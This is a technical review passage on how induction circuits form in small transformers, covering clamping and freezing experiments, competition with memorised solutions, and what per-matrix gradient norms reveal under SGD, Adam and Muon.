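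Guessing among all five labels gives a loss of log 5, or 1.61. The loss soon reached a plateau near log 2, or 0.69, where the model gave roughly equal probability to the two labels in the context. The loss then dropped almost to zero, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. So the model could copy labels from the context to its prediction before it could choose between them, which the theory predicts if the output matrix learns first. However, the first-layer heads also contributed directly to the prediction before the drop, so the second layer's output matrix may not have done all the early copying.

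To find what causes the drop, Singh and colleagues started from a toy model in which the prediction is a product of three vectors. With single numbers instead of vectors, and all the targets equal to 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and a grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. Clamping c to 1 raises it to about 0.1, and clamping both b and c raises it to 0.9. The loss falls exponentially from the start when only one number is left to learn, but plateaus first when there are two or three. Singh and colleagues used this difference as a test. If a part of the circuit learns along a smooth exponential curve when the rest is supplied, it probably contains no further interacting parts.

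They applied the test to a model with only one active second-layer head, the strongest one in the full model.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 sequences |
| first-layer attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| previous-token attention and its copied output | matching and copying in the second layer | sharper drop, over about 75,000 sequences |
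| correct second-layer attention | copying the label to the output | smooth exponential |
| copying the label to the output | first layer and second-layer matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 sequences |
| first-layer output and copying to the output | second-layer matching | close to exponential |

From these curves they identified three interacting subcircuits: attention and copying in the first layer, query-key matching in the second layer, and copying of the retrieved label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two. None of the clamps left only the first layer to learn, so the claim that this layer forms a single smooth unit is an inference.

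The three subcircuits correspond roughly to the three matrices. $W_K^2$ performs the matching, and $W_O^2$ and the second layer's value matrix together perform the copying to the output. The first-layer subcircuit includes $W_K^1$ but also the first layer's value and output matrices, which Bietti and colleagues froze.

The short context may partly explain the second row of the table, where supplying the ideal previous-token attention barely changed the loss curve even though it fully replaces $W_K^1$. With two pairs, the first label already gives half of its attention to its own image before training, and the second gives a quarter. Perfect attention therefore strengthens the useful copy by only a factor of two to four. At position 100 of a sequence in Bietti and colleagues' data, the factor would be 100.

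The third row probably overstates the importance of the first layer. In that clamp, Singh and colleagues gave the second layer the previous and current tokens separately, not added together as they normally are. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier, so part of the speed-up may come from the cleaner input.

In Singh and colleagues' model, the output stage also depends on parts of the first layer, whereas the matrix $W_O^2$ in the simplified theory does not. They removed groups of first-layer heads from the trained model while keeping the second layer's attention weights unchanged. Removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, but removing the other five lowered it to 34.27%, because those five helped prepare the values that the second layer copies. When they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token during training, learning became much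 slower.

One study clamped activations, the intermediate values of the computation, because fixing weights gave misleading results. In one test, a new model was given the trained first layer of another run. Its second layer learned much faster if both runs had started from the same random weights, because each run stores copied tokens in its own directions of the residual stream, and a second layer from a different start has to learn to read them. Bietti and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the matrices that determine those directions.

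Clamping also showed an influence opposite to the top-down order. Singh and colleagues fixed the attention of one second-layer head at different levels of accuracy. With all of the attention on the correct label, copying improved exponentially from the start. Less accurate attention slowed learning, and an even split between the two labels brought back the usual plateau. $W_O^2$ may learn first, but it learns the rest of the copying faster once the attention has focused.

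### Which subcircuit sets the time of the drop

Whether matching or copying determines when the drop happens can depend on the data. Singh and colleagues changed the data and measured how fast each of these subcircuits learned with the others clamped. Adding character classes delayed the drop in the full model and slowed matching but not copying, so they attribute the delay to matching. Adding labels also delayed the drop, but copying became much slower and matching did not. Singh and colleagues didn't show the corresponding curves for the first layer alone.

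The results for the number of classes and labels held in most of five random initialisations. In some runs, a full model with 15 labels learned as fast as one with 10.

A subcircuit can delay the whole circuit without being the last to form. If copying takes twice as long to reach a useful strength, matching receives its signal later and finishes later, but it still forms last. The experiments with more labels are therefore compatible with the top-down order.

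### Later experiments that supply the attention

The "smeared key" experiment of Olsson and colleagues (2022), described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), was a precursor to clamping. It built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so that an induction circuit could form in a single layer. Like the first-layer clamp, this supplied what the first layer would otherwise have to learn.

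More recent studies have intervened on attention in tasks other than induction. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they fixed the embeddings and the key and query matrices at their values from a finished run and trained the layers above from scratch, the plateau almost disappeared. Fixing the final feed-forward network, or the embeddings together with the output layer, made little difference.

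*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used a similar intervention on two other tasks, learning a linear map and predicting cellular automata. In the harder settings, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but they converged in under 1,000 when their attention scores were biased towards the correct pattern.

These results agree with the theory that attention accounts for most of the plateau, while the output side is comparatively easy to learn. They don't test which of two attention layers learns first, because the models of Gopalani and Hu and the linear-map model have only one. Supplying attention shows that the other parts can learn quickly once it is there, but not that attention would have formed last.

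Some recent interventions change the data instead of the model. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses induction by masking part of the loss. It also reports that Wang and Murfet could accelerate, delay or prevent the circuit's formation in a small language model by reweighting individual tokens. These interventions act on all the matrices at once, so they cannot show which matrix depends on which.

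### From dependence to order

Freezing and clamping show that one part of the circuit needs another to learn. In an undisturbed run, the matrices can still learn in a different order than this dependency suggests, because a small amount of learning in one matrix may be enough for the next to start learning.

In the three-coordinate model of Muşat and colleagues, with n = 16 pairs and equal learning rates, γ reaches 1/2 long before β. If β had a learning rate about 80 times higher, the two would reach 1/2 at about the same time, and with a still higher rate β would get there first. The gradient of β would be proportional to γ in all three cases, so a freezing experiment would show the same dependence each time. This matters for the models of Singh and colleagues because Adam can partly even out differences in gradient size.

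Evidence about order has to come from runs without intervention. When Bietti and colleagues trained $W_O^2$, both key-query matrices and the feed-forward layer together, recall in $W_O^2$ rose quickly at first while predictions from the context improved only slightly. They attribute the later improvement to the key-query matrices, which learn more slowly. This supports the first step of the top-down order, but they do not say which of the two key-query matrices learns first in that run. They base their claim that the second layer learns before the first on the freezing runs, where "before" means easier to learn with the other matrix frozen.

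Singh and colleagues found similar evidence on their own task. They took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a normal run and gave each one perfect second-layer attention, so that the remaining loss depended on copying to the output. Separately, they gave the same checkpoints perfect first-layer attention, which left both matching and copying to the model. The loss fell earlier in the first test than in the second. If matching had formed before copying, the two losses should have fallen together, so matching probably formed after copying. The second test supplies previous-token attention whether or not the model has learned it, so it can't show whether that attention formed before or after matching.

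The same group later exchanged whole layers between checkpoints in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). Each character in the task kept its label throughout training. The model first learned to read labels from the context with an induction circuit and later relied mostly on stored labels. Giving any checkpoint after the initial plateau the second layer from the end of training barely changed the model's behaviour. Fixing the embeddings and first layer at an earlier checkpoint stopped the behaviour from changing further.

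The second layer had therefore settled early, while the first-layer heads later switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. This is the clearest case of a second layer reaching its final form before the first. But the model no longer uses the induction circuit after that switch, so the result doesn't show which layer learned first while the circuit was forming.

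The weight matrices can also develop in an order that attention patterns don't show. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed every head in an undisturbed two-layer model and found that previous-token heads and induction heads emerged simultaneously. The three-coordinate equations similarly predict that attention in both layers focuses only during the sudden drop in loss, even though β emerges well before α. Simultaneous emergence in attention is therefore compatible with a top-down order in the matrices or the reverse. Only measurements of the weights or their gradients could distinguish the two.

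## How competing solutions and training data change the gradient the circuit receives

Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer in their freezing experiments and counted only predictions that a complete circuit gets right. In ordinary training, simpler solutions reduce the same loss as the circuit, and some form earlier because they need only one matrix.

These solutions compete with the circuit by reducing the prediction error, which scales the gradient of every matrix. If another part of the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the error for that token is 0.1 instead of nearly 1, and the gradient the circuit receives from that prediction shrinks about tenfold. The circuit still receives the full gradient from predictions that the simpler solution gets wrong.

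### The feed-forward layer and the choice of triggers

When Bietti and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer together with the three attention matrices, it learned the global bigrams first. These are the frequencies with which one character follows another across the whole training set. A single associative memory can store them:

$$W_F=\sum_{i,j}\log\pi_b(j\mid i)\;w_U(j)\,w_E(i)^\top,$$

where $\pi_b(j\mid i)$ is the probability that character j follows character i. The current character reaches this memory at full strength from the first step, whereas the answer in the context initially reaches $W_O^2$ with a weight of only 1/T, or 0.4% for T = 256.

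The feed-forward layer and the circuit also interfered with each other late in training, when the recall probe for $W_O^2$ and the fit of $W_F$ to the bigrams both got slightly worse. By then, the input to $W_F$ included the induction head's output, which $W_F$ may use to choose between a repeated pair and a global bigram. A falling recall score at that stage does not necessarily mean that the circuit is working less well.

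The circuit formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were less common, and when triggers were drawn at random for each sequence instead of being fixed. Bietti and colleagues hypothesise from the recall curves that few or rare triggers delay $W_O^2$, because the data then contain fewer output tokens. They suggest that random triggers mainly delay the key-query matrices, because $W_K^2$ has to store more pairs. With five fixed triggers, it needs only five associations. If each sequence instead draws five triggers uniformly from 65 characters, each character is a trigger in only one of every 13 sequences on average.

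The recall curves could have other explanations. Few or rare triggers reduce the number of useful predictions for all three matrices, and $W_O^2$ could show the delay first because it learns first. When triggers are fixed, the probe for $W_K^2$ covers only those triggers, so random triggers make the test harder. But neither change would let the key-query matrices learn before $W_O^2$, and random triggers should widen the gap between them.

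When Bietti and colleagues drew the output tokens from the global bigrams instead of uniformly, $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ fitted their target associations less well, and accuracy fell on test sequences with uniform outputs. Bigram outputs are less diverse, and the feed-forward layer can predict many of them, which probably also weakened the circuit's gradient signal.

### Twenty-eight directions, four of which matter

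In July 2026, Musat and colleagues formalized the competition between solutions in a way that allows exact statements about gradients. They define a class of block-list tasks, in which the context is a list of short blocks of tokens and the model must predict the next token of the last block. The induction task is the case with two-token blocks. The class also includes tasks that require matching longer phrases or chaining several look-ups.

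The vocabulary has common and rare tokens. Each common token has a fixed partner, such as a surname that usually follows a first name, so the model can store the pair in its weights. Rare tokens have no fixed partner and get new embeddings in every sequence, so the model can predict what follows them only from the context.

Fixed partners break the rotation symmetry that confined the 2025 model to 19 directions, but any relabelling of the common tokens that keeps partners paired still leaves the distribution unchanged. The average gradient can then contain two kinds of token map. The identity matches each token with itself, and a map C matches each token with its partner. Two-token blocks also have two position maps, one to the same position and one to the previous position.

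The first layer can use any of these four maps, which gives 4 directions. The second layer can also use any of the four, and its query and key can each read either the original embedding or the first head's copy, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 directions. The final layer can apply either token map to the original token, to a copy made by either head, or to a copy that has passed through both, which gives another 8. The total is 28 directions, however wide the model is.

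Musat and colleagues prove that weights inside this 28-dimensional set stay there under population gradients. They observed in training that weights outside the set move towards it, but they do not prove this. In the proof, they treat each key-query product as a single trainable matrix and fix each head's value and output maps so that copies from different heads never overlap. They only sketch how the result might extend to trainable value maps.

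In a two-layer model with one head per layer, four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably. Three were the circuit's coordinates α, β and γ. The fourth, δ, is the strength of C in the final layer. This term predicts the current token's partner without using attention, so it performs in-weights learning, as the feed-forward layer does in Bietti and colleagues' model.

Ablations confirmed these roles. With only α, β and γ intact, accuracy on sequences of rare tokens was 75%, compared with 77% for the full model. Removing any one of the three reduced it to 5% or less. With δ alone, the model predicted 99% of memorised partners correctly when the context did not contain the pair.

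### How much signal memorised pairs remove

The effect of memorised pairs depends on two frequencies. The first, $f_r$, is the probability that a token is rare. The second, $f_v$, is the probability that a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. Theorem 2 of Musat and colleagues says that once δ is large, the circuit's average gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{\text{circuit}}L_{\text{with memory}}\;\approx\;\big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\,\nabla_{\text{circuit}}L_{\text{without memory}} .$$

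For $f_r=f_v=0.1$, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The circuit loses 81% of its signal.

| Query | Share of queries | Signal left once the pairs are memorised |
|---|---|---|
| rare token | 10% | all |
| common token followed by its partner | 81% | almost none |
| common token followed by another token | 9% | all |

For a rare token, C returns zero, so the prediction and the gradient stay the same. When the usual partner follows a common token, δ already gives the partner nearly all the probability, so almost no error remains. When another token follows, δ puts the probability on the wrong token. The correct token's probability stays near zero, as it was before δ grew, so the error that trains the circuit hardly changes.

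That last step assumes the usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the context. If it does, the circuit can retrieve it by mistake, which changes the gradient. Musat and colleagues give an error term of order $n(1-f_r)/V_c$ for this case, where $V_c$ is the number of common tokens. With four pairs, 16 common tokens and $f_r=0.1$, the error term is about 0.2, as large as the factor of 0.19. The formula is therefore reliable only when the common vocabulary is large compared with the context.

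The assumption that δ grows without limit also conflicts with the data whenever $f_v$ is above zero. Before the circuit works, the best prediction from the current token alone gives the partner a probability of $1-f_v$, not 1. For $f_v=0.1$, δ would stop growing when that probability reaches 0.9, leaving about a tenth of the signal in the 81% of queries that the formula treats as solved. This would raise the factor by about 0.08, to about 0.27.

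The published training run barely tests the theorem. Its tokens were rare with probability 0.9, so the predicted factor was at least 0.9. Musat and colleagues report that δ levelled off well before the circuit's coordinates had moved much, but the losses in their ablations suggest that δ was still small at the end. The loss was 4.38 with the output layer at zero, which is log 80 for the 80-token vocabulary, and 4.34 with δ alone. Only about a tenth of the queries were common tokens, so this 0.04 drop means that δ lowered their loss by about 0.4, raising the partner's probability from 1.3% to about 1.9%. That is enough to rank the partner first, which explains the 99% accuracy, but it removes hardly any of the circuit's signal.

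### Repetition within a sequence

Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again. In the block-list tasks, burstiness b is the number of times the pair that answers the query appears in the context. By Theorem 3 of Musat and colleagues, the circuit's average gradient is b times as large as it is with a single copy, as long as the context contains many more than b pairs.

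The proof splits the gradient into one contribution per pair. Pairs unrelated to the query contribute zero on average, and each copy of the relevant pair contributes the same amount. The copies share one softmax, which causes a relative error of order b/n. The error is about 5% with n = 100 pairs and b = 5, but about 50% with n = 4 and b = 2.

Burstiness can therefore offset the effect of memorised pairs. With a factor of 0.19, about five copies of the relevant pair would restore the circuit's original signal.

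Burstiness strengthens the early signal to the key-query matrices less than a shorter context does, so Muşat and colleagues overstated this effect when they suggested in 2025 that burstiness might act like a shorter context. The early signal for β is proportional to 1/n², so halving the context makes it four times as strong, while a second copy of the pair only doubles it. The second copy doubles the induction head's attention to the correct label, but each label must still attend to its own item among just as many tokens.

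### What a shared factor does to the order

If competition multiplies the growth rates of α, β and γ by the same positive number c, the three coordinates follow the same path at c times the speed. They cross any threshold in the same order, but take 1/c times as long to reach it. In the earlier example with n = 16, γ, β and α passed 1/2 at about times 11, 260 and 450. With c = 0.19, these times would be about 58, 1,370 and 2,370. The order would also stay the same if c changed during training, for example as δ grew, as long as c was the same for all three coordinates at each moment.

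This conclusion is an inference, because the theorems do not cover order. Theorem 3 supports it most directly, since its proof derives the factor b separately for each of the three weight matrices. Theorem 2 gives only the slope of the loss along a direction that combines all three matrices, and different factors for different matrices could in principle average out to the same slope. But the proof shows that δ changes only the predicted probabilities, not how α, β and γ affect the logits, so the same argument should apply to each coordinate.

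Measured curves don't yet show whether the order in which α, β and γ emerge depends on the data. Musat and colleagues plotted all 28 coefficients over 250 training steps to show that only four grow, but they do not report when α, β and γ each emerged. A direct test would compare these times between runs with mostly rare tokens and runs with mostly common ones.

A competing solution can slow some weights more than others. In the model of Wang and colleagues, enlarging the 4-gram part of the target does not change how long the output weight γ takes to reach half its target, but the query and key weights grow at a rate proportional to $1/(1+r)^2$, where r is the relative size of that part. Raising r from 1 to 3 slows them fourfold, so they lag further behind γ. In this model, the 4-gram part reduces the share of the target that induction can explain, whereas memorised pairs remove the error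 on particular queries.

A delay can also determine whether the circuit forms at all. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks learned either an induction head or a memorised solution, with few cases in between. A gate in the network gives more weight to whichever subcircuit predicts the next state better, which suppresses the gradient of the other. One intervention slowed the circuit by reweighting the gradient of the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing the network's computation. This moved the boundary between the two outcomes, so slowing only the part that corresponds to $W_K^1$ was enough to change which solution the network learned in some cases. That would follow if $W_K^1$ were the last matrix to learn, but slowing any other necessary part might have the same effect.

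### Three possible circuits in three layers

In a model with three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can use any two of the layers. Musat and colleagues trained such a model on sequences of only rare tokens, so that in-weights learning couldn't help and the three possible circuits competed with one another. They restricted training to the seven directions that these circuits use.

All the directions started at zero except two matching strengths, β and β″, which started at random values between 0 and 0.6. β lets the second layer match tokens copied by the first, and β″ lets the third layer match tokens copied by the second. Across several thousand runs, these starting values largely determined which circuit the model learned.

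| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favoured this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | layer 2 | large β and large β″ |
| layer 1 | layer 3 | large β |
| layer 2 | layer 3 | large β″ |

The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting value of β, although it does not use β. This is probably because β passes a signal to the first layer's previous-token attention, which this circuit shares with the one in layers 1 and 2.

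The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large β″, which belongs to a competing circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The boundaries around the circuit in layers 2 and 3 were sharp because it uses the second layer to find the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 uses that layer for matching. The boundary between the two circuits that share the first layer was gradual.

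In a model with more than two layers, the top-down theory can therefore predict only the order of the roles (output, then matching, then previous-token attention), not a fixed order by layer number. The second layer's key-query matrix serves as $W_K^2$ in one of these circuits and as $W_K^1$ in another, so the theory predicts a different place for it in each.

These runs do not test that order either, because the matching strengths started ahead of γ. With a threshold of 1/2, a β that starts at 0.55 counts as emerged before the first training step, while γ is still at zero.

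## Gradient norms of each matrix: what the theory predicts and what has been measured

Any training script can log the gradient norm of every matrix, but the norms are an imperfect check on the top-down order. In an idealised run from zero weights, they follow that order. In ordinary runs, their ranking can differ even when the useful parts of the gradients appear in the predicted sequence.

### A run that starts from zero

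In the three-coordinate model of Muşat and colleagues, the rates of change early in training are approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx\frac1n,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{t}{2n^3},\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\frac{t^3}{8n^6}\qquad(t\ll n).$$

Doubling the time leaves the gradient for γ unchanged, doubles the gradient for β and multiplies the gradient for α by eight. On logarithmic axes, the three curves are straight lines with slopes of 0, 1 and 3. The single-step formulas of Bietti and colleagues imply the same slopes for $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ if training takes many small steps of equal size. The slopes test the theory more strictly than the order alone, because many theories could predict that the output matrix receives gradient first.

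The leading terms in the theory of Im and colleagues imply that the output matrix receives a constant gradient, the gradient of each value matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps s, and the gradients of the key-query matrices grow like s³ in every layer. The simplified model, where the value matrices keep fixed random values instead of starting near zero, predicts that the gradient of the second layer's key-query matrix grows in proportion to s. A fair test of each theory has to use the architecture it assumes.

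In the same model, a matrix's gradient norm can be much larger than the induction circuit's contribution to it. The first layer's key-query matrix can help an induction circuit only through the first layer's value matrix, the second layer's key-query and value matrices, and the output matrix. These grow like the second, fourth, second and first powers of sη, where η is the step size, so the circuit's part of the gradient is at most of order (sη)⁹. At sη = 0.04, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, while the factor in the matrix's whole gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so almost all of the norm comes from general correlations between tokens.

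Even the simplified transformer departs slightly from the ideal. The residual stream carries the first head's output directly to the final prediction, and Bietti and colleagues leave this path out of their calculation because its effect is close to zero when d is large. At d = 128, a random vector in the stream still changes a given logit by about 0.09. If all three trained matrices start at zero, the first layer's key-query matrix, $W_K^1$, therefore receives a small gradient on the first step, while the gradient of the second layer's, $W_K^2$, is exactly zero. Ranking the matrices by when their gradient norms first become non-zero would put $W_K^1$ ahead of $W_K^2$, although the early gradient on $W_K^1$ is mostly noise.

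### Random starting weights

When $W_O^2$ is initialized randomly, the weights that Lemma 4 gives to the positions in the gradient of $W_K^2$ have random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.09 at d = 128. The gradient therefore has a substantial norm from the first step, but it does not consistently strengthen the right pairs.

If training then adds 0.2 to the link between each retrieved token and its own prediction, the average link over 65 possible successors rises from about 0.01, with a random sign, to about 0.2. The signal for $W_K^2$ grows roughly eighteenfold as a result.

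The new link hardly changes the gradient norm. In a sequence of 256 positions, only one of which holds the answer, the random weights contribute 256 × 0.09² ≈ 2 to the squared norm of that sequence's gradient, in units that cancel. The new link contributes 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the squared norm by 2% and the norm by 1%. This estimate treats the positions as independent and equally likely to hold the answer, which is only roughly true of text with 65 characters, but a more exact count would not explain the difference between 1% and a factor of eighteen.

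In the freezing experiments, both key-query matrices must have received non-zero gradients even while $W_O^2$ stayed at random values. Logging those gradients would show how large a matrix's gradient norm can be when the matrix is learning nothing useful for the circuit.

### Sampling noise

The calculations so far concern the population gradient or a single sequence. A training run uses batches, and each batch adds noise to the norm. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, define the signal-to-noise ratio of a matrix's gradient G as

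$$\mathrm{SNR}(G)=\frac{\lVert\mathbb E[G]\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\big[\lVert G-\mathbb E[G]\rVert^2\big]}.$$

"Signal" in this ratio means the whole population gradient, not only the part that points towards the circuit. The average squared norm in the log is therefore $\lVert\mathbb E[G]\rVert^2\,(1+1/\mathrm{SNR})$. A matrix with a population norm of 1 and a ratio of 4 has a logged norm of about 1.1. A matrix with a population norm of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.04 has a logged norm of about 2.5, so its gradient appears larger than the first matrix's even though its population gradient is smaller.

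Some of this noise is unavoidable even when every sequence pushes the matrix in a useful direction. If each sequence contains one trigger, its gradient can strengthen only one of the V pairs that $W_K^2$ must store. If each such contribution has size 1 and there are V = 1000 equally likely triggers, the population gradient has a norm of 0.032, but a batch of 512 sequences gives a logged norm of about 0.054. With V = 65, the population norm is 0.124 and the logged norm is 0.132. A larger vocabulary can therefore raise the logged norm relative to the population norm even if each example is just as useful.

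Using two independent batches removes most of the error that noise adds to the measured gradient norm. The inner product of their gradients equals, on average, the squared norm of the population gradient, because the noise in the two batches is independent. Noise has less effect on the gradient's projection onto a known target direction. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, its component along any one direction of a 128 × 128 matrix is only about 1/128 of its norm.

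### Separate query and key matrices

The calculations so far use merged key-query matrices, but an ordinary transformer trains the two factors of $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ separately. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_K}L=W_Q\,\nabla_ML,\qquad \nabla_{W_Q}L=W_K\,(\nabla_ML)^\top .$$

In a product of two weight matrices, each matrix's gradient is small while the other matrix is small. A matrix can therefore appear to receive its signal late even if the signal for the product was present from the start.

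In the three-coordinate model with n = 16 pairs, the signal for β is about 1/512 once γ has settled near 1. If that signal stays constant, a merged β starting from zero reaches 1/2 after about 256 units of time. If β is instead the product of two numbers that both start at 0.01, their gradients start at 0.01/512 and grow exponentially, because each number increases the other's gradient as it grows. β then takes about 2,200 units to reach 1/2. Over that time, the gradient of each factor increases about seventyfold, although the signal for their product stays the same.

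Splitting the first layer's coordinate in the same way widens the gap between the two key-query matrices. Log α then grows at $1-A_1$ times the rate of β, where $A_1$ is the first layer's attention to the right item. If α starts at 0.0001, it reaches 1/2 only when β is about 9. With merged coordinates that start at zero, β is about 1 at that point. Small separate factors therefore reinforce the predicted order of the two layers, but they also make the time when the norms start to rise a poor measure of when the signal began.

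Work on other attention models has found similar delays. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the query and key matrices stay near their initial size ε during the first stage of training, which lasts for a time of order log(1/ε), while two other weight matrices quickly take on a simple structure. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues studied linear attention, which omits the softmax, and found markedly different learning trajectories depending on whether the query and key matrices were merged or separate. However, logging both matrices adds no information when they evolve identically, as they do in the linear attention model of *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), where both start as the same multiple of the identity.

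Initializing the weights at an ordinary scale largely avoids the delay. A random matrix whose entries have variance 1/d roughly preserves the length of the vectors it multiplies, so the gradient of each factor is about as large as the gradient of the product. Bietti and colleagues argue in an appendix that a product of two such factors can store the same associations as a merged matrix after one gradient-like update to each factor.

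### Adam and other optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes a weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead divides a running average of recent gradients, m, by the square root of a longer running average of their squares, v:

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Under Adam, multiplying every gradient of a weight by 0.001 leaves the weight's update almost unchanged, as long as the gradient stays well above the small constant ϵ. A matrix with a thousandth of another's gradient norm can therefore learn just as fast.

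In the three-coordinate model, this is enough to reverse the order. In an approximate solution with n = 16, no noise, a step size η of 0.001 and Adam's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, γ reaches 1/2 after about 600 steps, β after about 310, and α slightly before β. α and β overtake γ because their gradients are growing, which makes Adam's average of recent gradients exceed its longer-term average and the steps larger than η. If a gradient grows in proportion to time, the steps approach 1.7η. The gradient of γ shrinks as γ approaches 1, so its steps shrink too.

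In this example, the signals still begin in top-down order, with γ first, β one step later and α one step after that, but the order in which the weights reach a useful size changes. Under Adam, one would therefore need to log the weights to see this reversal and the raw gradients to see the dependence behind them.

Noise limits this effect. When the random part of a gradient is much larger than its mean, $\sqrt v$ mostly measures noise, and the average step is about η times the ratio of the mean to the noise. If the mean gradient is 1% of the noise, the weight moves about 1% as fast as it would without noise. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that the noise-free reversal is not inevitable, since they trained their model with Adam and it probably still learned to copy before it learned to match.

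Muon, a newer optimiser, removes even more information about gradient size. It splits the accumulated gradient matrix into independent directions and gives each one the same strength, so a full-rank update to a 128 × 128 matrix has a norm of 11.3η whatever the size of the gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of such updates for linear attention, under which all the heads learn at the same time. This result concerns heads within one layer rather than the matrices of an induction circuit, but it is another reason to treat a learning order found with SGD as specific to SGD until someone has tested other optimisers.

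### Onset and peak

A matrix's gradient also shrinks when changing that matrix further would, for the moment, barely reduce the loss. The closed-form derivatives for Muşat and colleagues' three-coordinate model show how much this affects the ranking. For n = 16, under ordinary gradient flow and squared loss, the run described earlier gives approximately these signals.

| Time | Signal for γ | Signal for β | Signal for α |
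|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.031 | 0.0010 | 0.000006 |
| 260 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| 450 | 0.0003 | 0.0035 | 0.0033 |
| 600 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| 627 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The signal for γ begins high and almost disappears during the plateau. It returns more strongly when the loss drops, because the retrieved vector now contains more of the correct label and a larger output weight becomes useful. All three signals peak at nearly the same time, with α's peak the largest, β's second and γ's the smallest. Ranking them by largest gradient therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by earliest gradient.

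How the threshold is set matters just as much. With a fixed threshold of 0.001, γ passes at once, β at a time of about 11 and α at about 250. If each curve instead has to reach 10% of its own maximum, γ still passes at once, but α passes at about 600 and β at about 610. The plotted gradients are the same in both cases and contain no noise, so rescaling the curves is enough on its own to swap the order of the two key-query matrices.

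### What has been measured

The earliest closely related results concern networks that have not learned anything yet. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how strongly an attention layer's output depends on its value, query and key matrices at initialisation. They assumed uniform attention, as the circuit theories do at the start. Write S for the layer's output, X for the matrix whose T rows are the token vectors and $\bar x$ for their mean. If all the vectors in the layer have dimension d and the weights have variance 1/d, their formulas become

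$$\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\rVert^2=dT\,\mathbb E\lVert\bar x\rVert^2,\qquad
\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert^2=\frac{1}{dT^2}\,\mathbb E\Big[\lVert X\rVert^2\,\big\lVert X^\top X-T\bar x\bar x^\top\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The key matrix behaves like the query matrix. The last factor measures how much the tokens differ from one another. If all tokens have the same vector, a condition Noci and colleagues call rank collapse, this factor is zero because moving attention from one position to another changes nothing. They prove that the query and key gradients of the loss then vanish too.

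For T orthogonal tokens of length r, the value norm is about $r\sqrt d$ and the query norm is about $r^3/\sqrt d$, so the ratio of query to value is about $r^2/d$. If d = 128, the query norm is 128 times smaller than the value norm for tokens of length 1, and the two are equal for tokens of length $\sqrt{128}$. Rescaling the token vectors can therefore create or remove a hundredfold difference between the matrices before training starts. These formulas describe the layer's output rather than the loss, but by the chain rule the same differences carry over to the loss gradient.

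Noci and colleagues also measured gradient norms in randomly initialised transformers that normalise the stream after each residual connection. Relative to the first layer, the query and key gradients became smaller with depth, while the value gradients became larger. If a two-layer model followed the same trend, its key-query gradient at the first step would be larger in the first layer than in the second, the reverse of the top-down order. But that ranking would reflect how random layers mix tokens, not what either layer had begun to learn. Noci and colleagues suggest that such mismatches in gradient size help explain why adaptive optimisers are common in transformer training.

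Later work extended the analysis of initialisation but did not track gradients as a circuit formed. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) adds a second failure mode, entropy collapse, in which each query attends to a small fixed set of tokens regardless of the input. For a 60-layer BERT model, the paper uses its theory to identify the starting values that avoid both failure modes, and models with either one failed to train. This kind of theory can identify starting values from which a circuit could form, but it does not predict the order in which the circuit's matrices receive gradient signal.

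More recently, Fan and colleagues tracked the signal-to-noise ratio of gradients while training the language model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with AdamW. The ratio was consistently lower when training used rewards for correct final answers than when it used worked examples. For a robot-control model, they recorded the effective rank of the gradients, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the gradient. In measurements taken every 900 steps over 4,500 steps, the vision part always had the highest effective rank and the action part the lowest. Both results show that gradient statistics other than the norm are practical to log, though neither is about an induction circuit.

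*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) comes closer in form, since it calculates gradient norms separately for the query, key and value blocks of each attention head. But it uses them to choose which heads to remove from a model, rather than to follow heads as they develop.

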